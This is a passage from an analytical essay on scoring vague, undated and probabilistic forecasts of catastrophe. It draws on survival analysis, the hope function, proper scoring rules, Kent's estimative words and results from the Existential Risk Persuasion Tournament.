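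*A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues, 2025) measures how large this effect is for words about the past. Native English speakers rated sentences such as "Tom had his birthday recently", given how long ago the birthday was. The survey covered six events, four expressions and seven time intervals for each combination, with 100 people rating each event. The researchers fitted a model in which each expression has one fixed meaning and each event stretches or shrinks it. The stretching factor was 935 minutes for brushing teeth and about 2.3 million minutes for a marriage, a ratio of roughly 2,500 to 1. The fitted curves imply that "recently" falls to half strength about two hours after someone brushes their teeth, and seven or eight months after a wedding.

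If "soon" works the same way, a forecaster who says civilisation will collapse "soon" can claim to have meant a long interval, because few events are rarer. But these studies cover everyday events such as weddings, and applying their findings to the end of the world would be a guess. Direct measurements of how many years people take "soon" or "imminent" to mean when the event is a disaster are hard to find.

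According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, researchers found that warnings of imminent climate catastrophe became more common in public discussion, while the average date at which people expected climate change to transform the planet stayed at about 2060. This might mean that "imminent" can cover several decades. But the people who wrote "imminent" might equally be different from those who wrote "2060", and an average can't separate the two groups.

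A scorer has to set the deadline for "soon" by convention and say so. For a worldwide catastrophe, five, ten and thirty years would be reasonable early, middle and late deadlines. The research doesn't establish thirty years as the limit, but a vague word can still have clear cases. Kenneweg and colleagues give the example of "tall". Nobody can name the exact height at which a person becomes tall, but someone who is 2.5 metres tall clearly qualifies. Similarly, a disaster that has not arrived after thirty years did not come soon.

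### A default rule

Three ways of setting a deadline work best in a fixed order. The first is to use a date the forecaster gave for the same event at about the same time. If there is no such date, the forecaster is alive, and the earliest plausible deadline has not passed, the assessor should ask the forecaster for a date and publish the answer. If neither method gives a date, the assessor should use the latest one that a listener at the time would naturally have understood, expressed as the end of a calendar year. If an earlier reading would change the verdict, the assessor should note this next to the verdict.

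The latest natural reading of "our lifetimes" in the 1970 claim is the expected lifetime of a young adult in the audience. The scorer does not know who was in the audience, so they use the later of the two figures, which sets the deadline at the end of 2031. In December 2026, the scorer would record the claim as "pending; failed if 'our lifetimes' means the speaker's". The same order of steps works for a warning that AI will cause a disaster "within a few years".

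The best objection to this rule is that it is far too slow. The speaker would be 101 before the forecast could be judged. Governments might have acted on the speech in the 1970s, and other people might have trusted the speaker's next ten warnings, while the speaker had no recorded failures. Worse, the rule seems to reward vagueness. A colleague at the same meeting who had the courage to say "by 1985" would have failed 46 years before the speaker did.

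There is a partial answer to this. A pending claim earns no credit, so the vague speaker has only delayed being scored and has not beaten the precise one. The scorer can also count the quiet years as evidence while waiting. Suppose the speaker was certain of a collapse by the end of 2031 and thought it equally likely in each of the 62 years from 1970. If no collapse has happened by the end of 2026, only five of those years will remain, so the speaker will have given that outcome a chance of 5 in 62, or about 8%. The evidence would then favor a rival who gave it 99% by about 12 to 1. That figure assumes equal chances, and a speaker who expected the danger to build up slowly would lose less.

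The objection is otherwise right that a generous deadline delays the formal verdict, sometimes until nobody cares. Forecasters who want a quicker verdict can name a year. If they don't, a shorter deadline would mean marking them wrong while their words could still come true, which would give them a good reason to dismiss the record.

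## Scoring a claim that gives no date

A warning that gives no period never expires, unlike one that covers "our lifetimes". Suppose somebody wrote in January 1986, "A blight will destroy most of the world's wheat harvest." By the end of 2025, farmers had brought in forty ordinary harvests. These cannot refute the claim because, as Popper argued, no finite number of observations can refute a bare existence claim, but they may still be evidence against it.

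### Four treatments

A scorer can leave the claim out of the record, keep it pending indefinitely, give it a default deadline, or count each year without the catastrophe slightly against it. The table applies each option to the blight claim.

| Treatment | After 10 quiet years | After 40 quiet years | If a blight strikes in year 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | No entry | No entry | No entry |
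| Pending for ever | Pending | Pending | Came true |
| Default deadline of 30 years | Pending | Failed | Still failed |
| Count by degrees | Pending, with weak evidence against | Pending, with more evidence against | Came true |

Leaving vague claims out is often the only practical choice. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, looked for studies of the accuracy of long-range forecasts and gave imprecise wording as one reason it learned so little from them. But exclusion discards good forecasts along with bad ones. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu found that Microsoft's leaders gave time frames too vague to score, but credited the leaders with "uncanny accuracy" about which technologies would matter. Exclusion also makes it easy for forecasters with a poor record to keep it from getting worse by no longer giving dates.

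A claim that is kept pending forever can only be scored as a success. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who signed the 2010 letter to Ben Bernanke, told Bloomberg in 2014 that core inflation would go above 2%, adding, "I don't know when, but they will." By 2021 it was far above 2%. A scorer who had kept the claim open would now mark it as true, but inflation is likely to pass 2% at some point whatever a central bank does, so the success hardly supports the letter's case against the bond purchases.

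A default deadline prevents this by inventing a time limit the forecaster never gave. Arb gave undated predictions by science fiction writers the average span of their dated ones, but its spreadsheet at least has separate columns for "imputed" and "dated" scores. The invented date also makes the score change abruptly. Under a thirty-year default, the blight claim had lost no credit on the last day of 2015 and had failed the next day. No single default could suit warnings about both bank failures and asteroids.

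Counting by degrees requires someone to judge how long a wait the warning implied, and it produces a set of ratios instead of a verdict. It is still the best of the four methods, because it uses the evidence from every year without a catastrophe and doesn't treat the forecast as if it named a date. The scorer leaves the formal status as "pending" and records the strength of the evidence next to it.

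### What forty quiet years rule out

A forecaster may be certain that the blight will come but have no idea when. We can model this with a constant hazard rate, so that the chance of a blight in the next year is the same however many years have passed without one. If the average wait is T years, the probability of going t years without a blight is e^(−t/T).

| Average wait | Chance of 10 quiet years | Chance of 40 quiet years |
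|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 37% | 1.8% |
| 30 years | 72% | 26% |
| 100 years | 90% | 67% |
| 1,000 years | 99% | 96% |

Forty years without the predicted catastrophe nearly rule out the "soon" version of the claim, but are only weak evidence against the slow versions. So long a quiet period is about 37 times as likely if the average wait is 100 years as if it is 10, but only 1.4 times as likely if the average wait is 1,000 years as if it is 100. A reader who initially thought average waits of 10, 30 and 100 years equally likely should now give them probabilities of about 2%, 28% and 70%. Anybody who defends the claim today is therefore in effect defending a slow blight, which is much less urgent than what many readers would have understood in 1986.

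*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the "rule of 3", a shortcut drug-safety researchers use for this calculation. If none of n patients has a particular side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. After forty years without a blight, the upper limit is 3/40, or 7.5% a year, which corresponds to an average wait of about 13 years. The paper adds that seeing no side effects in a trial doesn't show that the drug has none.

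The constant rate is a poor assumption for many dangers. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003), an introduction for cancer researchers, gives leukaemia patients as an example of a hazard rate that rises over time and patients recovering from surgery as an example of one that falls. A fungus that is slowly evolving to attack wheat would have a rising rate. Suppose the rate starts at zero and climbs in a straight line, with the average wait still 30 years. Ten quiet years then have a probability of 92%, compared with 72% under a constant rate, so they are very weak evidence against the forecast. The probability of 40 quiet years is almost the same under both patterns (25% rising, 26% constant), but for 60 years it is only 4% under the rising rate, compared with 14% under the constant one. A forecaster can fairly say that the danger builds up slowly, but that only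 delays the point at which the quiet years count heavily against the forecast.

### The hope function

Most readers of a warning are not certain that the disaster will come, and their doubt changes the calculation. In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) use the example of a lost letter to study this problem. There is an 80% chance that the letter is in your desk, which has eight equally likely drawers. As you open one empty drawer after another, the letter becomes less likely to be in the desk but more likely to be in the next drawer. The hope function describes how these two probabilities change.

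For a forecast, let p be the initial probability that the event will ever happen, and F the share of the possible time that has passed without it. The probability that it is still to come is

p(1 − F) / (1 − pF).

The numerator is the chance that the event will happen but has not happened yet. The denominator is the chance that it has not happened yet, whether or not it ever will.

To use this for an undated claim, someone has to estimate the longest time the event could plausibly take to happen. Suppose a reader in 1986 thought the blight had a 90% chance of happening, spread evenly over the next 50 years.

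| Quiet years so far | Chance that the blight is still to come | Chance of a blight in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1.8% |
| 25 | 82% | 3.3% |
| 45 | 47% | 9.5% |
| 49 | 15% | 15% |

Falk and colleagues explain why the columns move in opposite directions by using a desk with ten drawers. The letter is equally likely to be in any of them, but two are locked and stand for "somewhere else". After four drawers turn out to be empty, four unlocked and two locked drawers remain, so the probability that the letter is in an unlocked drawer is 4/6, and the probability that it is in the next one is 1/6. In the blight example, the 10% chance of "never" equals about 5.6 years at 1.8% each. After 45 quiet years, five years remain, so the probability that the blight will still come is 5/(5 + 5.6), or 47%.

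Few people work this out unaided. Falk and colleagues gave 61 students, 36 of them psychology undergraduates and the rest in their last year of high school, two problems, one about the letter and one about a late-night bus that might have stopped running. Thirty-five students said the long-run probability falls and 27 said the short-run probability rises, but only 12 got both directions right, and no student gave a correct set of numbers.

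In about two-thirds of the answers, the student kept one probability constant. Some kept the whole desk at 80% however many drawers were empty. One wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" Others kept each drawer at 10% and subtracted 10 points from the desk's probability for each empty one, so after seven empty drawers they gave the desk 10%, when the correct answer is 33%. The researchers suspected that statistics courses had contributed. Students learn that past coin tosses don't affect the next one, and some apply that lesson to a search, where past failures are informative.

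The locked drawers helped, and 18 of 54 new students solved that version, but none of them then solved the bus problem, which has the same structure. In another survey, 109 students got 56% of the locked-drawer answers right, and again none solved the bus problem.

### "It won't happen" and "it is overdue"

A critic who concludes from 45 quiet years that the blight won't happen makes a similar mistake. Those years have lowered the probability, but only to 47%, and the next year is about five times as dangerous as the first one was. The critic's conclusion would be reasonable for someone who started with a probability of 10%, which would now have dropped to about 1%. The disagreement is then mostly about the original argument for the danger, and the quiet years cannot settle it.

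A believer who says that the blight is overdue has noticed that the chance of it arriving in the next year has risen, but not that the chance of it ever arriving has fallen. This reasoning is sound only for someone who was certain at the start that the blight would come. Falk and colleagues cite a Sherlock Holmes story in which the detective deduces that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl. Each time a bust is empty, he grows more confident about the next one and never considers that his theory might be wrong.

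Even the rise in the yearly chance depends on a window that closes. Falk and colleagues describe a drunk man who tries keys in the dark and can't set aside the ones that have failed. With every failed attempt, the chance that he will ever open the door and the chance that his next try will work both fall. A constant hazard rate has the same effect. Suppose the blight has a 90% chance of being a real danger, with an average wait of 30 years if it is. After forty years without it, the chance that it will ever come has dropped to 70%, and the chance for the next year has dropped from 3.0% to 2.3%. Under a constant rate, a catastrophe is never overdue, so anyone who calls it overdue should explain why time is running out or why the hazard is rising.

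The result also depends on when the count begins. The online edition of Falk and colleagues' chapter quotes a similar calculation by Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who assumed that machine intelligence had the same chance of arriving each year after a founding conference in 1956. Fifty-six years without it would have a probability of 0.3% if the yearly chance were 10%, but would be unsurprising if it were 1%. They noted that starting from Alan Turing's paper of 1950, or from a conference in 2008, would give a different answer. The natural starting point for scoring a forecast is the day it was made, because the forecaster already knew that the event hadn't happened before then.

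### Observations that have not ended

Medical statisticians often deal with cases whose outcome they don't yet know. Clark and colleagues use the records of 825 women diagnosed with ovarian cancer in Edinburgh in the 1990s. By the end of 2000, 550 had died. For the other 275, the researchers knew only that each had lived at least until her last contact with the clinic. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Leaving these women out would overstate how deadly the disease was, and treating them all as cured would understate it. The standard method counts each woman for as long as the researchers know she was alive.

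An undated claim that has not yet come true can be treated as a censored observation. The blight claim has been open for forty years, so the wait is longer than forty years by an unknown amount. A scorer who leaves such claims out until they come true makes the same mistake as a medical researcher who drops the patients who are still alive. *DeepSurv*, a paper on predicting patients' survival, warns that discarding censored cases can bias the results.

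Counting only the warnings that came true can greatly underestimate how long such disasters take to happen. Suppose there are ten undated warnings about ten different disasters. Two came true, after 10 and 20 years, and the other eight have each been pending for 40 years. The average wait for the two that came true is 15 years. If all ten disasters have the same constant hazard rate, a better estimate of the average wait is the total years watched divided by the number of disasters that happened, which is 350 divided by 2, or 175 years.

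The method requires that the reason for ending an observation be unrelated to the event. Clark and colleagues mention patients who leave a trial because they are getting worse. Forecasters might similarly withdraw their warnings when the danger starts to look remote. If the scorer stopped counting at that point, the remaining warnings would make disasters look more frequent than they are. The scorer should keep counting disaster-free years after a withdrawal and record the withdrawal separately.

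Some patients never have the event a study tracks, such as a relapse, however long researchers follow them. *No cure for cure models* discusses statistical models that allow for this "cured" group, which corresponds to the chance of "never" in the hope function. Researchers cannot tell which patients are cured, because they look just like patients who have yet to relapse. But when a large group is followed for a long time, a survival curve that stays flat for years suggests that some are cured, as *A Weibull mixture cure frailty model for high-dimensional covariates* explains. A single forecast has no such curve, so its p has to come from the reasons for expecting the disaster.

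### Finding a part that can be tested

Good reasons for expecting a disaster usually imply something about the years before it. A theory of wheat blight might predict that a fungus able to defeat the common resistance genes will appear in farmers' fields within ten years. Suppose the chance of this is 80% under the theory and 20% under a calmer view. If no such fungus appears, the evidence favours the calmer view by 4 to 1. Ten years without the blight itself would be far weaker evidence if the expected wait was a century. The essay *You can't really bet on doom* recommends this approach to people who expect a catastrophe from AI, since they will be more convincing if their view of the world has been right about other things.

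An intermediate prediction is useful only if it is less likely under the rival view, and the forecaster should state it in advance. If the scorer derives it from the theory instead, the forecaster can say, perhaps correctly, that the theory never implied it.

Sometimes a forecaster publishes a more testable claim alongside the undated one. The letter to Bernanke also said the bond purchases would not achieve the Federal Reserve's aim of promoting employment. Bloomberg reported that unemployment fell from 9.8% to 6.1% over the next four years. This counts against the signatories, but not decisively, because nobody can observe what unemployment would have been without the purchases. John Taylor, an economist who had signed the letter, replied that the recovery was the slowest ever.

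Advice can also reveal the time horizon of an undated forecast. "Do not save for retirement" is sensible only if the catastrophe will probably come before the listener can use the money. For a 30-year-old who expects to stop work at 65, that means within about 35 years. If the forecaster gives 55-year-olds the same advice, the horizon shrinks to about ten years. The same inference works for predictions of good news. *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* (Schrager, 2026) disputes Elon Musk's prediction that AI will create enough abundance to make retirement saving unnecessary. Musk put this a decade or two away, but even without that figure, his reference to retirement saving would have suggested decades rather than centuries.

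The advice also implies a rough probability. If savings grow by 2% a year after inflation, a dollar saved at 30 is worth two at 65, so spending it at once is better only if the chance of catastrophe by then is above 50%. The true threshold is higher, because a survivor with no savings would need the money badly. If the blight claim had come with this advice for someone who was 30 in 1986, the advice would have turned out badly by 2021, when that person turned 65, even though the forecast itself was still pending. The scorer can record the implied horizon as a separate claim, marked as an inference.

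How believers handle their own money is harder to interpret. *The Economics of Faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2012) tested followers of Harold Camping, a radio preacher who taught that Judgment Day would fall on May 21, 2011. In the two weeks before that date, they were offered a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum, up to $500, four weeks later. Of the 23 followers in the analysis, 22 preferred the $5 to any later sum on offer. The same choice was given to 29 Seventh-day Adventists, who expect an "imminent" return of Christ but believe that nobody can know the date. The median amount they required to wait was $7, which is normal for laboratory studies, yet on average they gave Judgment Day about a 40% chance of coming within their lifetimes.

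The experiment shows that the Adventists didn't take "imminent" to mean within the next four weeks. It cannot distinguish a horizon of thirty years from one of three hundred, because money received next month would be worth having in either case.

Over longer periods, ordinary behaviour is weak evidence that a forecaster is insincere. *You can't really bet on doom* quotes the psychologist Paul Bloom on a computer scientist who gave AI a 99% chance of making humanity extinct in about ten years. The scientist avoided the question when Bloom asked whether he was saving for retirement, and Bloom suspected that the scientist's views had no effect on how he lived. The essay argues that most people follow social norms whatever they believe, and that even people with a fatal diagnosis change their non-medical spending very little. Strange financial choices could also lose forecasters the trust of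 the people they hope to persuade. A scorer should therefore look at what forecasters publicly advise rather than at their personal finances.

### Dangers without early signs

Some real dangers give no warning. Falk and colleagues discuss a Graham Greene scene in which the rich Dr Fischer invites six guests to pull Christmas crackers from a barrel. He says that five contain cheques for two million Swiss francs and the sixth contains a bomb, but he may be bluffing. If there is a 50% chance that the bomb is real, the first guest's risk is 1 in 12. After five safe pulls, the probability of a bomb has dropped to 1 in 7. But only one cracker is left, so the last guest's risk is also 1 in 7, the highest of the evening.

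A scorer shouldn't require every theory of disaster to predict early signs. If a forecaster says in advance that there will be none, their absence doesn't count against the forecast. But the forecaster cannot later present a small outbreak as confirmation. If the theory and the rival view make outbreaks equally likely, the likelihood ratio is 1, and an outbreak is not evidence for either side.

Quiet years are evidence against a forecast even when the danger would give no warning. If a box of party crackers may contain a bomb, each cracker pulled safely makes the bomb less likely to exist, because a real bomb could have gone off at any pull. But forty normal harvests are almost no evidence against a blight that strikes without warning once in a thousand years, so people will have to judge that claim by what biologists know about the fungus.

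## Scoring "may", "could" and stated percentages

Many warnings have a clear deadline but give only a percentage chance of disaster, or say that it "may" or "could" happen. The 10% forecast of a wheat blight by the end of 2025 did not fail when the ten harvests passed without one, because its author had thought a blight unlikely. The author does score slightly worse than anyone who thought a blight even less likely, and a scoring rule measures the difference.

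### Two scoring rules

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 10% forecast of an event that didn't happen scores 0.1², or 0.01, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. For the same forecast, that probability is 90%, so the score is ln 0.9, or −0.11. A perfect score is again 0, and worse forecasts score lower.

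| Stated chance | Brier, no blight | Logarithmic, no blight | Brier, blight | Logarithmic, blight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | −0.01 | 0.98 | −4.61 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.11 | 0.81 | −2.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 95% | 0.90 | −3.00 | 0.0025 | −0.05 |

After a quiet decade, the person who said 95% scores terribly under both rules, while forecasts of 1% and 10% score almost the same. The difference between two people's logarithmic scores also measures how strongly the evidence favours one forecast over the other, because it is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them. The difference between 50% and 1% is 0.68, so the quiet decade favours the 1% forecast by about 2 to 1. It favours 1% over 10% by only 1.1 to 1.

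The choice of rule matters most for tiny probabilities. Suppose one person says 1%, another says 0.01%, and the disaster happens. Their Brier scores are almost the same (0.98 and 1.00), but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −9.2. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend logarithmic scoring for threats to human survival partly for this reason. It has a harsh side, since anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity and can never recover. (They also double the Brier score, so that it runs from 0 to 2. Check the scale before comparing scores from different sources.)

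### Why honesty pays

Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters can expect their best score by stating the probability they really believe. Take someone who privately believes 10% and announces some number q. Their expected Brier score is

0.1(1 − q)² + 0.9q² = 0.09 + (q − 0.1)².

The last term is zero only if q is 10%, so any other number makes the expected score worse. Announcing 50% to get attention raises it from 0.09 to 0.25, and announcing 0% to look sensible raises it to 0.10.

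Some reasonable-looking scoring rules don't reward forecasters for stating the probability they believe. If the penalty is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, rather than its square, someone who believes the risk is 10% expects a penalty of 0.18 for saying 10% and 0.10 for saying 0%, and so does best by denying the risk. A scorer who treats everything below 50% as a "no" gives forecasters no reason to distinguish 1% from 49%.

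Some scholars want a scoring rule that penalises a missed catastrophe more heavily than a false alarm, because a miss is so much worse. Karger and colleagues would keep the scoring neutral and let policy-makers weigh the harm once they have the forecasts. That seems right. A 1% chance of losing a billion lives is an expected loss of ten million, which is a strong case for action without inflating the 1%. If the rule encouraged forecasters to inflate their probabilities, policy-makers who knew this would have to guess how much to subtract.

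### How many quiet forecasts it takes

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) notes that when a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, it is hard to tell how much to blame poor judgement and how much to blame bad luck. A large set of forecasts is easier to judge, because the scorer can check whether about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happened. A match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies is called calibration.

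The set of forecasts has to be very large when the disasters are rare. If somebody makes ten independent forecasts of 10%, and those figures are accurate, there is a 35% chance that none of the disasters happens (0.9¹⁰), so that result would be unremarkable. The chance of seeing no disasters falls below 5% only at the 29th forecast. By then a well-calibrated forecaster would expect to have seen about three, and a scorer can fairly suspect that the 10% figures are too high. With forecasts of 1%, it takes 299 forecasts without a disaster to justify the same suspicion. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, an essay by a participant in a large forecasting tournament, puts the number of questions needed to tell skill from luck at around 100, and hardly anyone has published that many dated forecasts of catastrophe.

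These sums assume that the forecasts are independent, but forecasts about the same danger are not. Suppose 29 experts each give a 10% chance that the same blight will occur within a decade. If they are right about the odds, there is a 90% chance that it won't occur, and either way the scorer has only one outcome by which to judge all 29 forecasts.

Forecasts of different events can have the same problem. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a dangerous fungus exists and, if it does, a separate 50% chance that it will ruin the harvest in each country. They would put the chance of a ruined harvest at 10% in each of 29 countries. The chance that all 29 escape is just over 80%, and it would stay above 80% however many countries were added, because there is an 80% chance that the fungus doesn't exist. If all 29 did escape, a critic who treated the forecasts as independent would put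 the chance of that at about 5% (0.9 to the power of 29) and wrongly conclude that the forecaster had been refuted.

### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate stated that an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had produced the estimate, what odds this meant. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

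No attack came in 1951, so the estimate's Brier penalty is 0.04 if "serious possibility" meant 20%, 0.42 on Kent's reading, and 0.64 if it meant 80%. Depending on the reading, it was a decent forecast or a bad one, and the people who wrote it could not have said which.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to standardize the vocabulary. They first assigned odds to eleven phrases, but found that their evidence could not support such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers and defined five bands, each with a margin: "almost certain" (about 93%), "probable" (75%), "chances about even" (50%), "probably not" (30%) and "almost certainly not" (7%). They reserved "possible" for important events that were neither certain nor impossible but to which they could not assign odds, and ruled out strengthening it with words like "serious". Kent listed "could", "may" and "might" as synonyms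 for "possible".

Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", resisted. They liked phrases such as "may well", which he thought suggested odds without committing the writer to any. He gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary and of printing the chart at the back of every estimate.

Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers what chance they attached to words such as "probably" and "could". He counted a consensus if at least 70% of them answered within ten percentage points of the most common answer. They reached consensus on "probably", at 60% to 80%, and "unlikely", at 10% to 30%, but not on "might", "could" or "possibly". For "serious possibility", answers ranged from about 25% to 95%.

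"May" narrowly passed, with a range of 40% to 60%, but using that range to score warnings of disaster would be a mistake. If someone marked several numbers, Wark recorded the average. In his own example, a person who thought "possible" covered anything from 10% to 90% was recorded as answering 50%. Some of the 50% answers for "may" could therefore have meant "no idea". The analysts also judged the word without context, and few people who write that an asteroid may hit the Earth think an impact is as likely as not.

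### What rounding to words costs

Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military chiefs privately put its chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took as favourable. Friedman and colleagues open with this story, then measure how much accuracy forecasts lose when they use such phrases. Their data came from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament on world politics that ran from 2011 to 2015. They used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date.

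They first calculated the Brier scores of the original percentages. Then they divided the scale from 0% to 100% into bands, moved every forecast to the middle of its band, and scored it again. With three bands, a forecast of 70% becomes 83.3%. Two bands correspond to phrases like "we judge that", which convey only that something is more likely than not. Three bands correspond to "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence. They also tried seven equal bands and the seven unequal ones that US intelligence guidelines recommended. The table shows how much worse the average score became.

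| Forecasters | Seven official bands | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236% | 562% |

Superforecasters were the top 2% of participants each year. Their losses look enormous partly because their scores were so good that a small absolute loss is a large percentage. For most forecasters, using a carefully chosen set of seven phrases worsened scores very little.

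Most of the catastrophe estimates that people argue about lie in the lowest band. With seven equal bands, forecasts of 1% and 10% both become about 7%, so the disagreement disappears. Rounding forecasts in that band made superforecasters' scores 86% worse on average. Across all forecasters, the average score worsened by 3.4%, but the median score improved slightly. Fine distinctions between low probabilities were therefore informative when the best forecasters made them, but perhaps not very informative otherwise.

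The forecasts were made, on average, only 76 days before the question closed, so the study cannot show whether anyone can distinguish 1% from 3% in forecasts for the year 2100. It may also understate how much accuracy is lost by using words instead of percentages, because Friedman and colleagues assumed that a reader would take each phrase to mean the middle of its band, which Kennedy did not do.

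### When a word can be given a number

"A blight could destroy most of the world's wheat harvest by the end of 2025" has a clear event and a deadline, but "could" means only that the chance is above zero, so even ten good harvests cannot prove the forecast wrong. If the blight did happen, the forecaster would deserve little credit, because almost anyone would have agreed it was possible. A scorer should mark this forecast unscorable, along with forecasts that use "might", "possibly" or an unqualified "may".

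Kent noticed that if an important event has a 30% chance, the correct term on his chart is "improbable" or "unlikely", but a reader will find that far more reassuring than the writer intended. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 10% chance has the same difficulty, which helps explain why warnings so often use "may" or "could" instead.

A scorer can replace a word with a range of percentages if there is evidence of what the author meant. The best evidence is a percentage the author gave for the same event at about the same time, or a published key, like Kent's, that the author was following. Without either, the scorer can still use a range for the few words that most readers understand in the same way. For example, "A blight will probably strike by the end of 2025" can be scored at both ends of Wark's range, 60% and 80%, which gives a Brier score between 0.36 and 0.64 if no blight strikes. "Unlikely"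 would give 0.01 to 0.09. The ranges come from Cold War intelligence staff and are rough, but these two results are so far apart that the exact boundaries don't matter. As with the event threshold, the scorer should choose the range before looking at the outcome.

### The existential-risk tournament

The largest attempt to collect percentage forecasts of catastrophe by set dates is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, who were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, answered 172 questions. Some were about the next two or three years, and others had deadlines in 2030, 2050 and 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000.

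The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The all-cause figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The AI figures, for which the experts are AI specialists, come from a post that Hadshar wrote with the institute.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
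| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the participants argued for four months, with bonuses for persuading others, but neither side changed the other's views much. The researchers suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm their views because no result was likely to embarrass them soon. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

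The experts were not a random sample of their fields. According to a reader's comment on the announcement, which quotes the tournament report, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that has long taken extinction risks seriously.

Very small percentages can also depend on how the question is asked. In a survey of the public in the same report, cited in another comment, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages. A member of the institute's staff replied that the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible to this effect. That is plausible, but a scorer should still record which format the question used.

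If the century ends without a catastrophe, that outcome would favour the superforecasters by only 1.14 to 1, since they gave it 91% and the experts gave it 80%. The 2030 result would probably be even weaker evidence. The median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by then was 0.35% among the experts and 0.01% among the superforecasters, so if none happens, the result would favour the superforecasters by about 1.003 to 1.

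### A forecast nobody can collect on

Extinction forecasts have a further problem, because a scoring rule is proper only if somebody applies it whichever way things turn out. After an extinction nobody is left to award the points. (The tournament's definition allows for up to 4,999 survivors, but they would presumably have more urgent things to do.)

A forecaster gets the best Brier score on human extinction by stating 0%, whatever they believe. If humanity survives, someone who believes 10% and says so receives a penalty of 0.01, while a forecast of 0% receives none. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecast. Reputation creates the same incentive, because nobody would be left to credit a forecaster who was right. Forecasts of a catastrophe that kills 10% of people are less affected, because most of the audience would survive.

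### Scoring by other forecasters' answers

Rewarding forecasters for predicting something that is known at once can avoid both the long wait and the missing payout. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose recruiting forecasters with strong records, dividing them into two separate groups, and asking each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. Forecasters who expect the other group to be careful and well informed can do no better than to give their own best estimate of the truth.

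Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other may agree on an answer without doing any research. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize if their answers agree. All three could win by writing "zero". But suppose they know that one of them always does the research, and they expect thorough research to lead everyone to the same number. Then the other two can win only by doing the research too.

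In a test of reciprocal scoring, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices, a little under four weeks ahead. Some competed for prizes on the Brier score, and others on how close they came to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring). A control group entered a random draw. The median error, on a standardised scale where lower is better, was −0.53 with Brier scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group. Brier scoring did somewhat better on a second measure, which covered each person's whole range of estimates (−0.61 against −0.51). Over a few weeks, then, reciprocal scoring was only a little less accurate than Brier scoring.

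The tournament used a version of this method for every deadline after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters. Hadshar reports that people who predicted the others well tended to estimate lower risks. The best-scoring fifth of the AI experts put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts overall, though that fifth was only five people.

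The superforecasters' advantage does not establish that the lower estimates are better. It came from predicting other superforecasters, and they were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Hadshar adds that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. The theory also assumes that careful people will converge on one answer, but participants in this tournament were still far apart after four months of discussion. Because a reciprocal score measures how well someone knows what other people think, it cannot show whether a forecast for 2100 is right, and the scorer should leave that forecast as pending.

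### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on them, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other continuing the current trend. These formulas were hard to beat because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

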